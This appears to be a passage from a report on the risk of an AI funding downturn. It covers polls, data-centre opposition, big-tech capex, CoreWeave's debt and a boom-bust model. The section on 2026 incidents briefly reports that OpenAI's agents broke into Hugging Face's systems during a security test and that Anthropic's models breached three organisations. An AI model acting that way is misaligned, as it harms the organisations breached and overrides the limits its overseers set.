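Almost all of the change, a 14-point jump, came between 2022 and 2023, the year ChatGPT spread. An analyst who took that jump as a sign of a funding downturn would have warned of one near the bottom of the slump in investment, just before it recovered.

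The 2026 reading comes from 3,488 adults surveyed from 22 to 28 June. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that trends in concern differ by age, although the total is steady. Concern among people over 30 rose mainly in the first two years and has since levelled off, but among adults under 30 it kept rising and reached 55%, a majority for the first time. The share of all adults who expect AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next twenty years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71%.

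Other pollsters found a sharper turn against AI this year. In Gallup's polling, the share of people saying AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%, nearly back to its 2023 level of 40%. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, still higher than in 2023 or 2024. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 55% of 1,397 adults surveyed in March expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier.

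Poll results differ mainly because the questions do. Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026 in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% good, leaving almost nobody in the middle. Comparing one pollster's 39% with another's 57% therefore reveals little about change, and forecasters should follow a single question over time. These polls also cover only the United States, so they are a poor guide to customers elsewhere.

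### Distrust beside use

AI use has risen as public opinion of AI has worsened, which suggests that distrust is not driving customers away. The table shows use and opinion from the same surveys. The first row comes from *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew study of 5,119 adults (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), and the second uses the Quinnipiac figures in Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026).

| Survey | Use of AI | Opinion of AI |
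|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 49% use chatbots (33% in 2024) | 40% expect it to harm society, 16% to help |
| Newsmax, March 2026 | 51% use AI to research topics (37% in 2025) | 55% expect more harm than good (44% in 2025) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 59% used AI at least a few times in the past month | 39% expect it to harm the country, 18% to help |

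Pew changed its chatbot question between 2024 and 2026, so part of the 16-point rise may be due to the new wording. But Quinnipiac found a rise nearly as large.

People seem to judge AI's effect on themselves separately from its effect on everyone else. In the ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought chatbots hurt it. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet those under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

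Annenberg found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already like it may use it more, and it is hard to separate these explanations with a survey.

Many people still doubt the quality of AI output. Quinnipiac found that only 21% of Americans trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, while about half use AI to look things up. Many of these users could easily leave for something better. Many also use AI only lightly. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* describes a spring 2026 Economist/YouGov poll in which 23% said they used AI regularly and 31% said they never had. These poll questions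 don't cover who pays for AI, which only revenue data can show.

Concern about AI has risen along with its use for at least two years. A fall in use, together with more people saying that AI does tasks badly, would be a better early sign of lost customers than concern alone, but these surveys show neither.

### Did the 2026 incidents change opinion?

In July 2026, during a security test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation in August. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its own models had breached three organisations. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Such events will probably make people more afraid of what AI can do, and so increase demand for regulation.

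The general measures barely moved. In February, a Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly. In October, an AP-NORC poll, reported in Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, found 64%. The comparison is rough because 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", and AP-NORC's published answers leave almost no room for that response. If AP-NORC didn't offer that option, its figure should have been higher even without the incidents, so a large hidden rise is unlikely.

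More specific fears are common, but there are no earlier results to compare them with. In the October ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 33% a high risk of human extinction. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Very few wanted to stop AI altogether, and many preferred to slow it down. The main reason for not wanting to stop it was a belief that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

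CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), which reports a May poll, covers jobs, government policy and companies' motives, but not whether models might act on their own. Pew asked its yearly question in June, a few weeks too early. Pew's next poll will be the clearest test, if it keeps the question the same.

So far the incidents seem to have given people a vivid example of something they already feared. Demand for regulation was high beforehand. In an Annenberg survey that ended on 19 July, a day before OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, 68% said the government had done too little. The federal government has not acted on that demand. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 to stop states writing their own AI rules, and he called warnings about AI a hoax. People have instead put much of the pressure on states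 and towns, mostly over data centres.

### Opposition to data centres

Opinion on data centres has changed much faster than opinion on AI. Annenberg found that the share of Americans opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Over the same months, the share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026), based on 10,548 adults, shows that the share calling data centres mostly bad for nearby people's quality of life rose from 30% in January to 49% in August. The share calling them mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%.

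As with AI, the level of opposition to data centres depends on the question. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* put opposition at 71% in March, when Annenberg's figure was still 49%. Annenberg lets people say they neither support nor oppose a local data centre, and a quarter do. When Gallup asked about nuclear plants in the same words, 53% opposed one nearby, and it has never found more than 63% opposed in 25 years of asking.

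Most opponents of data centres object to the centres' practical effects rather than to AI itself. Half of those Gallup questioned mentioned the use of resources, mainly water and energy, and others cited noise, traffic or higher bills. In Annenberg's survey, heavy users of AI were about as opposed (60%) as people who never use it (64%). Better AI products would therefore do little to reduce the opposition, although cheaper electricity or quieter buildings might.

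This opposition has already stopped projects. Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local campaigns and sells its detailed findings, estimates in *Q1 2026* (2026) that opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 US projects worth about $130 billion between January and March. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) puts the total for all of 2025 at $156 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in one quarter.

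For scale, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) put the planned 2026 infrastructure spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. The value of the disrupted projects is not directly comparable, because it covers several years of building and a delayed project may still go ahead. Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) counted at least 1,500 centres in development in February, so 75 would be about 5% of them. The headline total also combines projects that were abandoned, moved or only delayed, which an analyst needs to count separately.

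### Ballots and state pauses

Data Center Watch counted statewide moratorium proposals in 14 states early in 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of passing the first. On 3 November voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counted 41 measures and found that voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40. Other counts are slightly higher. Most measures were narrower than a ban. Many applied only to data centres above a power limit, often 25 megawatts, or only for a set period such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval.

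Forty out of 41 is a weaker result than it looks, because towns already angry about a data centre are the most likely to hold a vote. There are still signs of a wider effect. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though the question did not measure which way the issue influenced them. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat after calling his opponent "the face of data centers", but a local researcher quoted in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) warned against drawing too direct a connection.

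Opposition to data centres can reach state policy quickly, even in a state that had welcomed the industry. On 3 August 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott, who had earlier supported expansion, ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the state's main grid. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that no further project could move forward until the audit was complete. ERCOT, the grid's operator, stopped its first group study of large power users and paused approvals to switch on data centres of 75 megawatts or more. Projects outside ERCOT's region, or with their own power and no grid connection, could avoid the order.

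On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres. That pause ended in mid-November, and some news reports described this as the end of the whole freeze. But National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign as of 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause, and ERCOT's audit reports were not due until 10 December. Companies could again get permits to build, but most projects in the queue still could not get power from the grid.

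Counting the whole queue as lost investment would overstate the damage from the pause several times over. The queue contained more than 1,800 projects, with requests totalling over 474 gigawatts, about five times the highest demand the Texas grid has met. Developers often request power for more projects than they expect to build. When ERCOT sorted the projects in September, it put 204, totalling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier and excluded 373, totalling 302.2 gigawatts, from its first study.

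Texas's pause on environmental permits for data centres may continue after Governor Abbott, who ordered it, leaves office. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that he lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws. New York also paused permits for large data centres this year.

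Lenders have reason to take local opposition to data centres more seriously than polls about trust. After the Texas order, lawyers writing in the National Law Review advised lenders to allow for approval delays of unknown length. But after the November votes, the same publication noted that data centres that already have permits and power become more valuable when new ones are harder to build, and may charge higher rents. Local opposition could therefore slow construction and raise the price of computing while customers still want more of it. If it became strong enough to cause a funding downturn, the downturn would start with a shortage of places to build, unlike the two earlier AI winters.

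## Private investment and how it is financed

Private money reaches AI mainly in three ways: investors buy stakes in start-ups, the largest technology companies build their own data centres, and lenders finance smaller firms that build data centres and rent them out. In 2026, start-up funding shrank from one quarter to the next while data-centre spending set records, and data-centre builders relied more on borrowing.

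### Start-up funding fell while capex rose

The table compares funding for AI companies worldwide with capital expenditure (capex) by Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft, in billions of dollars. The funding figures come from an online tracker, as cited in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous* (Minevich, 2026), an opinion column in Fortune. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the third-quarter capex figure, its growth and the total for the year so far, and the figures for the first two quarters are calculated from those.

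| $ billion | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding for AI companies | 239.1 | 153.1 | 103.3 |
| Capex of the four companies | about 133 | about 172 | about 210 |

Start-up funding fell by 57% in half a year while capital expenditure rose by more than half, so a count of private deals alone would miss the increase.

The fall in funding is weak evidence of a downturn, even if the tracker counted correctly. A few developers of large AI models raise so much that one deal can change a quarter's total. A single $100 billion round in the first quarter would explain nearly three quarters of the drop. Some of the biggest fundraisers have also moved to the stock market, and the money they raise there is not included in a count of private rounds. SpaceX, which runs the Colossus AI data centres, raised $86.2 billion when it listed in June, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz.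 That is almost as much as the tracker's total for the whole third quarter. Anthropic has listed since then, and OpenAI is preparing a possible listing next year.

Yearly totals also make the fall look smaller. If fourth-quarter funding matches the third quarter's, the tracker's total for 2026 will be about $599 billion. A full year at the third quarter's pace would come to $413 billion, a drawdown of 31%. That is too small to count at a threshold of 40% or 50%, even though quarterly funding had more than halved.

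The next table gives Fitzgerald's record of what the four large companies said they would spend in 2026, in billions of dollars.

| $ billion | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The July column matches the company documents it is based on. Meta (2026) gave the same range in its second-quarter results and explained that the range includes payments on finance leases, which are long rentals that work much like loans.

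The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *微軟資本支出低於預期！* (2026) that Microsoft's capital spending in the third quarter was $45.2 billion, below the company's forecast of $50 billion, because outside suppliers of computing capacity had fallen behind schedule. Forecasters who treat every shortfall in capital spending as a loss of confidence would have misread this one.

If the four companies keep to their plans, they will spend between $205 billion and $225 billion in the fourth quarter, roughly as much as in the third. Spending had grown by 22% the quarter before. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* cites a Financial Times figure of $232 billion for planned fourth-quarter spending, but even at that level growth would slow markedly.

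Most of the companies have promised to spend more in 2027 without naming a sum. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, expects a significant rise and will give details with the fourth-quarter results. Some reports put the figure above $300 billion, but that number does not appear in her quoted remarks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said 2027 spending would be well above this year's $220 billion, according to the German analysis *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026). Accounts differ on which period Microsoft's $170 billion covers. Most assign it to calendar 2026, but 聯合新聞網 assigns it both to the financial year ending in June 2027 and to calendar 2027. SpaceX plans the steepest increase, from about $88 billion this year to $278 billion in 2027, more than three times what it raised by going public.

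### From cash flow to borrowing

The source of the money matters more than the amount because it determines who can stop the spending. A company that builds data centres out of its own earnings can continue for as long as its managers want to. If the investment fails, its shareholders lose money, but nobody can demand repayment. A company that borrows must make payments on fixed dates and usually has to replace old loans with new ones. Its lenders can stop it building within months by refusing to lend more.

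Four large technology companies now spend nearly all their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests, on capex. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), a Turkish market report, shows that they spent $257.4 billion of the $401.7 billion they generated in the first nine months of 2025, or 64%. In the same months of 2026 they spent $496.7 billion of $498 billion, or more than 99%. The report's capex total is nearly $20 billion below Fitzgerald's because it counts only purchases of property and equipment.

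The average hides large differences between companies. Finance.ua reports free cash flow, the cash left after capex, for the third quarter alone. Microsoft had $18.6 billion left, while Amazon was $33.5 billion short, Alphabet $9.1 billion and Meta $2.1 billion. This was Meta's first shortfall since it listed in 2012. A year earlier, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion left.

Companies in this position first cut what they return to shareholders. Alphabet and Meta spent over $66 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026. With buybacks already at zero, they have to fund further growth in capital spending from higher earnings, new shares or debt.

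Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider unlikely to default, in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The same article gives Bank of America's estimate that the largest data-centre operators could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027 and fall about $163 billion short of covering it. These figures imply roughly $1 trillion of operating cash. The four companies are on pace for about $660 billion this year, so the estimate appears to rest on very fast growth in earnings, though the bank may count more companies. If their cash flow grew by 24%, as it did this year, the shortfall on the same spending would be about $340 billion.

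Companies with weaker credit pay more to borrow. Some sell high-yield bonds, which carry higher interest because default is more likely. Others use private credit, which means borrowing directly from investment funds. These loans rarely trade, so they have no public price, and problems can stay hidden until a borrower misses a payment.

Banks' totals for AI borrowing depend on what each bank counts. Morgan Stanley projected nearly $570 billion of AI-related debt in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. Bank of America's forecast, which includes public and private debt, implies about $523 billion for the same year. The bank expects borrowing to rise 31% to $685 billion in 2027 and then fall 23% to $531 billion in 2028, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*. Its forecast assumes that lending continues but still includes a sizeable drop, though one well short of half.

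Analysts watch CoreWeave, a neocloud (a firm that mainly rents out computing power for AI), more closely than any other company for signs of credit trouble. It expects capex of $37–39 billion this year and revenue of $13.0–13.3 billion, so it is spending nearly three dollars on capex for each dollar of sales. Its debt rose from $35.6 billion at the end of June to about $47 billion by its November results. Many of its loans use its chips as security. Allen Au, a start-up founder who writes for The Standard in Hong Kong, pointed out that a fall in the chips' resale value would hurt the lenders as well as the borrower.

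### How one dollar can count several times

Circular financing, in which a supplier funds a customer that then buys its products, makes demand harder to measure. CoreWeave buys most of its chips from Nvidia, which has also invested in CoreWeave. According to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave's Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*, Nvidia has agreed, until April 2032, to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell. The table uses invented amounts to show how one dollar moves through this arrangement.

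| Step | Cash that moves | What the companies report |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys new CoreWeave shares | $1.00 from Nvidia to CoreWeave | CoreWeave raises $1.00 |
| CoreWeave buys chips | $1.00 from CoreWeave to Nvidia | Nvidia sells $1.00 of chips; CoreWeave spends $1.00 on capex |
| Other customers rent computing power | $0.60 from customers to CoreWeave | CoreWeave earns $0.60 |
| Nvidia rents what is left unsold | $0.20 from Nvidia to CoreWeave | CoreWeave earns another $0.20 |

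The companies' accounts now contain $1.00 of chip sales and $0.80 of cloud revenue. An analyst adding them up would count $1.80 of demand for AI, although only $0.60 came from anyone other than the two partners. The same dollar also appears once in the funding figures and once in capex. If Nvidia stopped investing, all these measures would fall together, so they are not independent signals.

Borrowing makes the loop larger. Suppose lenders give CoreWeave three dollars more because Nvidia has put in one dollar and promised to buy unsold capacity. If CoreWeave spends all four dollars with Nvidia, Nvidia's sales rise to four dollars, and the lenders carry much of the risk.

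Nvidia's sales are still real sales of working chips, and the shares it owns may gain value. Its promise to buy CoreWeave's spare capacity may never cost it anything, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October that CoreWeave did not need a backstop. Deutsche Bank estimated that about two thirds of CoreWeave's backlog, the revenue it expects under signed contracts, came from companies with investment-grade credit ratings, such as Microsoft and Meta, according to UA.News' *CoreWeave CDS spreads exceeded 1,000 bps*.

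It is not always clear which customers are independent, though. OpenAI has committed about $22 billion to CoreWeave. Minevich reports that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio data-centre campus built for OpenAI. Some of the 60 cents in the example could therefore depend on the chipmaker too. Large companies have begun to use similar arrangements. Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which all sell data-centre chips.

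### The market stress of autumn 2026

Investors began to charge CoreWeave much more for credit in mid-October. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that bonds the company sold in June at a yield of 9.675% were trading at about 15% in the week to 16 October. The average yield on high-yield debt that week was 8.41%, the highest in 18 months. The German report *CoreWeave Anleihe* (2026) gives the yield on a CoreWeave bond due in 2032 as about 15% in mid-October, 14.5% at the end of the month and over 16% on 6 November.

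Yields on CoreWeave's existing bonds rose as their prices fell, which did not raise the company's payments. At a 16% yield, a bond like the one due in 2032 would sell for a little under 80 cents on the dollar. CoreWeave would pay more on its next loan, because new lenders would want similar returns.

Credit default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against default, gave a similar warning. Traders quote the yearly cost in basis points, hundredths of a percentage point. Insurance on CoreWeave's debt for five years cost about 1,155 basis points on 6 November, or $1.155 million a year for $10 million of debt. S&P Global's Gavan Nolan treats 1,000 as the usual sign of credit stress. A standard approximation turns the price into a probability of default:

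P(default within T years) ≈ 1 − e^(−sT ÷ (1 − R))

s is the yearly cost as a share of the debt, and R is the share that lenders recover after a default. Over five years, with the usual assumption of 40% recovery, 1,155 basis points gives a default probability of 62%, close to the 60% and 63% reported in the press. With 20% recovery it gives 51%.

These figures overstate the real danger because sellers of the swaps charge extra for taking on risk. Nvidia's swaps cost about 139 basis points on the same day, which the formula converts into an implausible 11% chance that one of the world's most profitable companies will default within five years. Changes in price and differences between companies are more useful than the probability itself. Over the previous month, the cost had risen by 76% for Nvidia, 49% for Broadcom and 44% for Amazon, all from low levels.

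CoreWeave's accounts show why lenders were worried. CoreWeave (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier, and operating income of $207 million. Its net interest cost was $846 million, about four times its operating income. The company forecast interest of $1.05–1.15 billion for the fourth quarter (dpa-AFX, *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss*, 2026).

Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, told employees that the company's backlog more than covered its debts. The backlog was $132.5 billion at the end of September. CoreWeave keeps about 62% of its revenue before interest, tax and depreciation, so at that margin the backlog would produce about $82 billion, compared with about $47 billion of debt. But CoreWeave still has to build much of the promised capacity, and must borrow or raise money to do so before the revenue arrives. The backlog also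 includes amounts that the company only estimates, and customers pay only if it delivers.

Demand did not look weak. *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter. Its shares rose by almost a fifth the day after the results. Jim Chanos, an investor who bets on falling shares, objected that the company earned a pre-tax return of only 2–3% on its capital. That would not cover the interest on bonds it sold in June, let alone the higher yields investors demanded in November.

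Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports that the company's finance chief responded by ruling out more unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current yields. Intrator expects customers' advance payments and partners such as Nvidia to fund most of next year's spending. Expensive credit may therefore increase circular financing before it reduces construction, in which case capital spending figures would not show the stress at first.

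Share prices also fell, and by early November the Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, was 10% below its peak. Alphabet's shares fell 12.3% in one day after its October results, although its cloud revenue had doubled. By 18 November Nvidia's market value was nearly $2 trillion, or over 30%, below its 6 October record.

The fall resumed in December. On the 4th the Nasdaq 100 lost 2.6% and Nvidia 7.8%, while CoreWeave and two other data-centre companies, Nebius and Iren, each lost more than 11%, according to a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). In Asia, South Korean chipmakers were among the hardest hit. The best evidence for the latest level of CoreWeave's swaps is Prior's *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk* (2026), in the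 Foreign Policy Journal, which puts them at a record 1,314 basis points on 25 November. No filing or wire report cited here confirms that figure, so it deserves less weight than the earlier ones.

Three separate worries contributed to the December fall. Investors had read that OpenAI's revenue was behind its internal targets. Nvidia was about to miss the deadline for a quarterly filing after a scandal involving Huang, and senators had questioned him about the suspected diversion of chips. Interest rates were also high. The ten-year US Treasury yield was about 5%, and the Federal Reserve was expected to raise its rate again within days. Nvidia's troubles with Congress are weak evidence about demand for AI, while expensive credit would affect data-centre builders even if demand stayed strong.

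The stress had not yet caused a funding downturn. The chip index that Reuters follows was still up 32% for the year after the December fall. Companies sold $67 billion of AI-related bonds in five deals between 29 October and 6 November, while CoreWeave's swaps were near their peak. Lenders were distinguishing between strong and weak borrowers, and the strong ones do most of the spending. Trouble would be more likely to spread if Oracle, which is rated BBB, lost its investment-grade status. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank warned that funds barred from holding lower-rated debt would then have to sell its bonds.

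### How bankers and fund managers read it

Financiers at a Hong Kong summit in early November disagreed about whether the boom would last. iDNES.cz, relaying Bloomberg, quotes Emmanuel Roman, head of the bond manager Pimco, who expected a fall at some point, after which things would break. He thought US interest rates, war in the Middle East or a crisis in the euro area could trigger the fall. John Connaughton, chair of the investment firm Bain Capital, said there were certainly bubbles that would eventually burst. Howard Marks of Oaktree Capital had recently said that too many investors were chasing the same opportunities.

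Leaders of big banks and investment firms were more hopeful. David Solomon of Goldman Sachs expected obstacles but said capital markets were still active. Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley thought total AI capex could reach $10–15 trillion, though he worried that it might leave less money for companies' other needs. Jon Gray of Blackstone considered some scepticism healthy but warned against underestimating the productivity gains. Bruce Flatt of Brookfield called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity for investors on the right side.

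Their financial interests explain part of the disagreement. A bondholder receives at most the promised interest and repayment, so Pimco has reason to focus on what could go wrong. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley earn fees when companies raise money, and both led the SpaceX and Anthropic share sales. Bain Capital buys companies and gains when they grow, so self-interest doesn't explain everyone's view. Nobody quoted gave a date or a size for the fall, and most of these statements could turn out to be true together.

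Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, makes a better argument against alarm. He notes in Ma (2026), *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'*, that people had treated each sign of weakness over three years as the end of the boom, but the market went on to reach new highs. Ma's examples include Nvidia's market value passing each trillion-dollar mark, the shock in early 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model, and Sam Altman's admission that a bubble existed.

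Greenhaus is right that the false-alarm rate for market scares is high, although a three-year forecast made in early 2025 could still come true. CoreWeave's bonds also provide a direct measure of the cost of borrowing, which most of the earlier scares did not. Greenhaus himself expected rising interest rates to put pressure on the most speculative parts of the boom, but said he did not know which increase would be the breaking point.

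Joseph Brusuelas, chief economist at the consultancy RSM US, said after the December fall that the AI bubble was deflating rather than bursting, according to NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data*. Analysts at the research firm Gartner were gloomier about the smaller builders, predicting that costs would force over 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently. Many could survive as parts of larger companies, so spending might fall less than it would if they all closed.

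### A model of booms and busts

Economists have long argued that investment can overshoot without any outside shock. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models this mathematically for linked technologies. Each technology has four quantities that change over time, x, y, z and u. In the table, yₖ is demand for a neighbouring technology, and the other small letters are fixed rates.

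| Quantity | Rate of change | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Supply, x | bz − dx | Investment adds supply, and old supply disappears |
| Demand, y | ry(1 − y/u) − αxy | Demand grows towards the market's capacity, and supply satisfies it |
| Investment, z | αxy − cz | Sales attract investment, which fades without them |
| Market capacity, u | σ × max(0, Σyₖ − y) | Demand for related technologies enlarges the market |

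The rate α sets how strongly sales attract investment, and σ sets how fast growth spreads between technologies. Capacity cannot shrink.

Roman and Bertolotti first studied one product in a market of fixed size, with u at 100. If α is below 0.001, too little investment arrives and supply falls to zero. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, the market stabilizes. Above that, supply, demand and investment cycle indefinitely, because new supply keeps arriving after demand is used up. Investment then dries up, supply wears out, and demand recovers until the next boom.

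A larger market makes this worse. When the market is at rest, demand equals cd ÷ (αb), regardless of the market's size, u. A larger market therefore has more room for demand to rebound, so each recovery is faster and attracts more investment. The critical value of α, above which swings begin, is inversely proportional to u. With the paper's baseline rates, swings begin once α × u passes about 0.5, so an α of 0.001 causes them in a market of 600 but not in a market of 100.

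That calculation assumes a fixed market, so it is only a rough guide to the full model, which links ten technologies with about five neighbours each. The simulations agreed with it: with α at 0.001, slow spreading between technologies (σ of 0.001) led to a steady state, and faster spreading (0.005) led to irregular booms and busts. Capacity kept growing through the busts, and each boom tended to be larger than the last. Networks in which a few technologies have most of the links became unstable sooner.

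The model implies that a growing market does not protect investors from a collapse, but it cannot show that AI is close to one. Roman and Bertolotti chose its rates to illustrate typical behaviour and did not estimate them from AI data, so nobody knows which side of the threshold the industry is on. Their comparison with reality rests on a resemblance between simulated demand and 6.1 million sales of non-fungible tokens, digital certificates of ownership that boomed around 2021. They call the model "not predictive in a temporal sense". Two simulated runs that started with almost the same demand soon moved far apart, so even a correct version could not date a crash far in advance.

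The model also leaves out how investment is financed. Investment responds to sales in the same way whether the money comes from profits, bonds or a supplier, and there is no interest rate. The same α sets both how quickly supply satisfies demand and how strongly sales attract investment, so the model does not isolate the effect of overinvestment. Its chaotic runs end with demand falling to zero, which has not happened to any major computing technology after a bust. Roman and Bertolotti conclude that a new AI winter is plausible but not inevitable, which most forecasters would already have accepted.

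### Spending that outlasts confidence

Capital spending is a poor early warning sign because companies commit to it years ahead. Meta's contracts with CoreWeave are worth $35 billion and run through 2032. Microsoft signed a deal of almost $20 billion with Nebius that lasts into the 2030s. Amazon's cloud business has a backlog of $578 billion. A customer that loses faith in AI in 2027 could still owe payments in 2031, and the builders would keep reporting revenue and spending. Minevich expects a wave of distressed and half-used data centres between 2028 and 2031, long after lenders first began charging more for loans.

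Commitments also fail if the customer cannot pay. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its target, according to media reports cited by Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). A long contract with a company that depends on new investors is reliable only while investors keep funding it. Backlogs could therefore stay high for years and then shrink suddenly when one large customer renegotiates.

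Some capex is easier to stop than the rest. S&P Global (2026) reports that about 60% of Alphabet's planned spending goes on servers and 40% on data centres and networking. At Microsoft, about 75% of third-quarter capex went on short-lived equipment such as chips, up from half a year earlier. A company can cut chip orders much faster than it can abandon a half-finished building, so the shift towards chips may make total capex fall sooner in the next downturn than the length of the contracts suggests.

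New contracts, new bond issues and next year's spending plans should fall before capex does, because they reflect decisions that companies and lenders are making now. Alphabet's spending figure for 2027, which it has promised to give with its fourth-quarter results, will be an early sign of whether the autumn's losses have changed companies' plans.

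## Testing market prices for a bubble

If AI shares were overpriced before they fell in autumn 2026, they could fall much further, and companies that raise money by selling shares would have less to spend. Economists have statistical tests for overpricing, and in 2026 two teams applied new versions to AI companies. Their results conflict, partly because nobody can observe what the shares are worth.

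### Price, fundamental value and bubble

Formally, the price of a share has two parts:

price (P) = fundamental value (F) + bubble (B)

The fundamental value is what the share's expected future payments to its owner are worth today. Investors value a distant payment less than an immediate one, so they discount it by the yearly return they require, r:

F = D₁ ÷ (1 + r) + D₂ ÷ (1 + r)² + D₃ ÷ (1 + r)³ + …

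D₁ is the payment they expect next year, D₂ the one after that, and so on. The bubble is whatever remains of the price. It never pays anything, so investors will hold it only if they expect to sell it for more:

expected bubble next year = (1 + r) × bubble today

Suppose $20 of a share's $100 price is a bubble, and investors require a return of 8% a year. They must expect the bubble to be worth $21.60 in a year. If they think there is a one-in-five chance that it will vanish by then, it has to reach $27 if it survives, a rise of 35%. A bubble that might burst therefore has to grow quickly, which is why economists look for accelerating prices.

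Fundamental value is hard to estimate because it depends on payments many years away. If payments grow at a steady rate g, the sum simplifies to F = D₁ ÷ (r − g). With a first payment of $2 and a required return of 8%, a share is worth $50 if payments grow by 4% a year and $100 if they grow by 6%. If the share's price is $100, half of that price is a bubble under the first forecast and none of it is under the second. Growth forecasts for AI companies often differ by far more than two percentage points. Wang and Chen (2026) note in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that small changes in an AI company's assumed profit margin, market share or equipment lifespan can greatly change its estimated value.

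An analyst needs to know an asset's fundamental value to tell whether its price contains a bubble. Past prices can't be used to estimate that value unless the analyst already knows whether they contain a bubble.

### The test for explosive prices

The most widely used test, from Phillips, Shi and Yu's *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1* (2013), looks only for the acceleration that a bubble should produce and does not estimate the fundamental value. Central banks use it to monitor markets.

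It starts with a regression, which estimates how the change in a price this month depends on its level last month:

Δyₜ = α + β × yₜ₋₁ + (effects of recent changes) + uₜ

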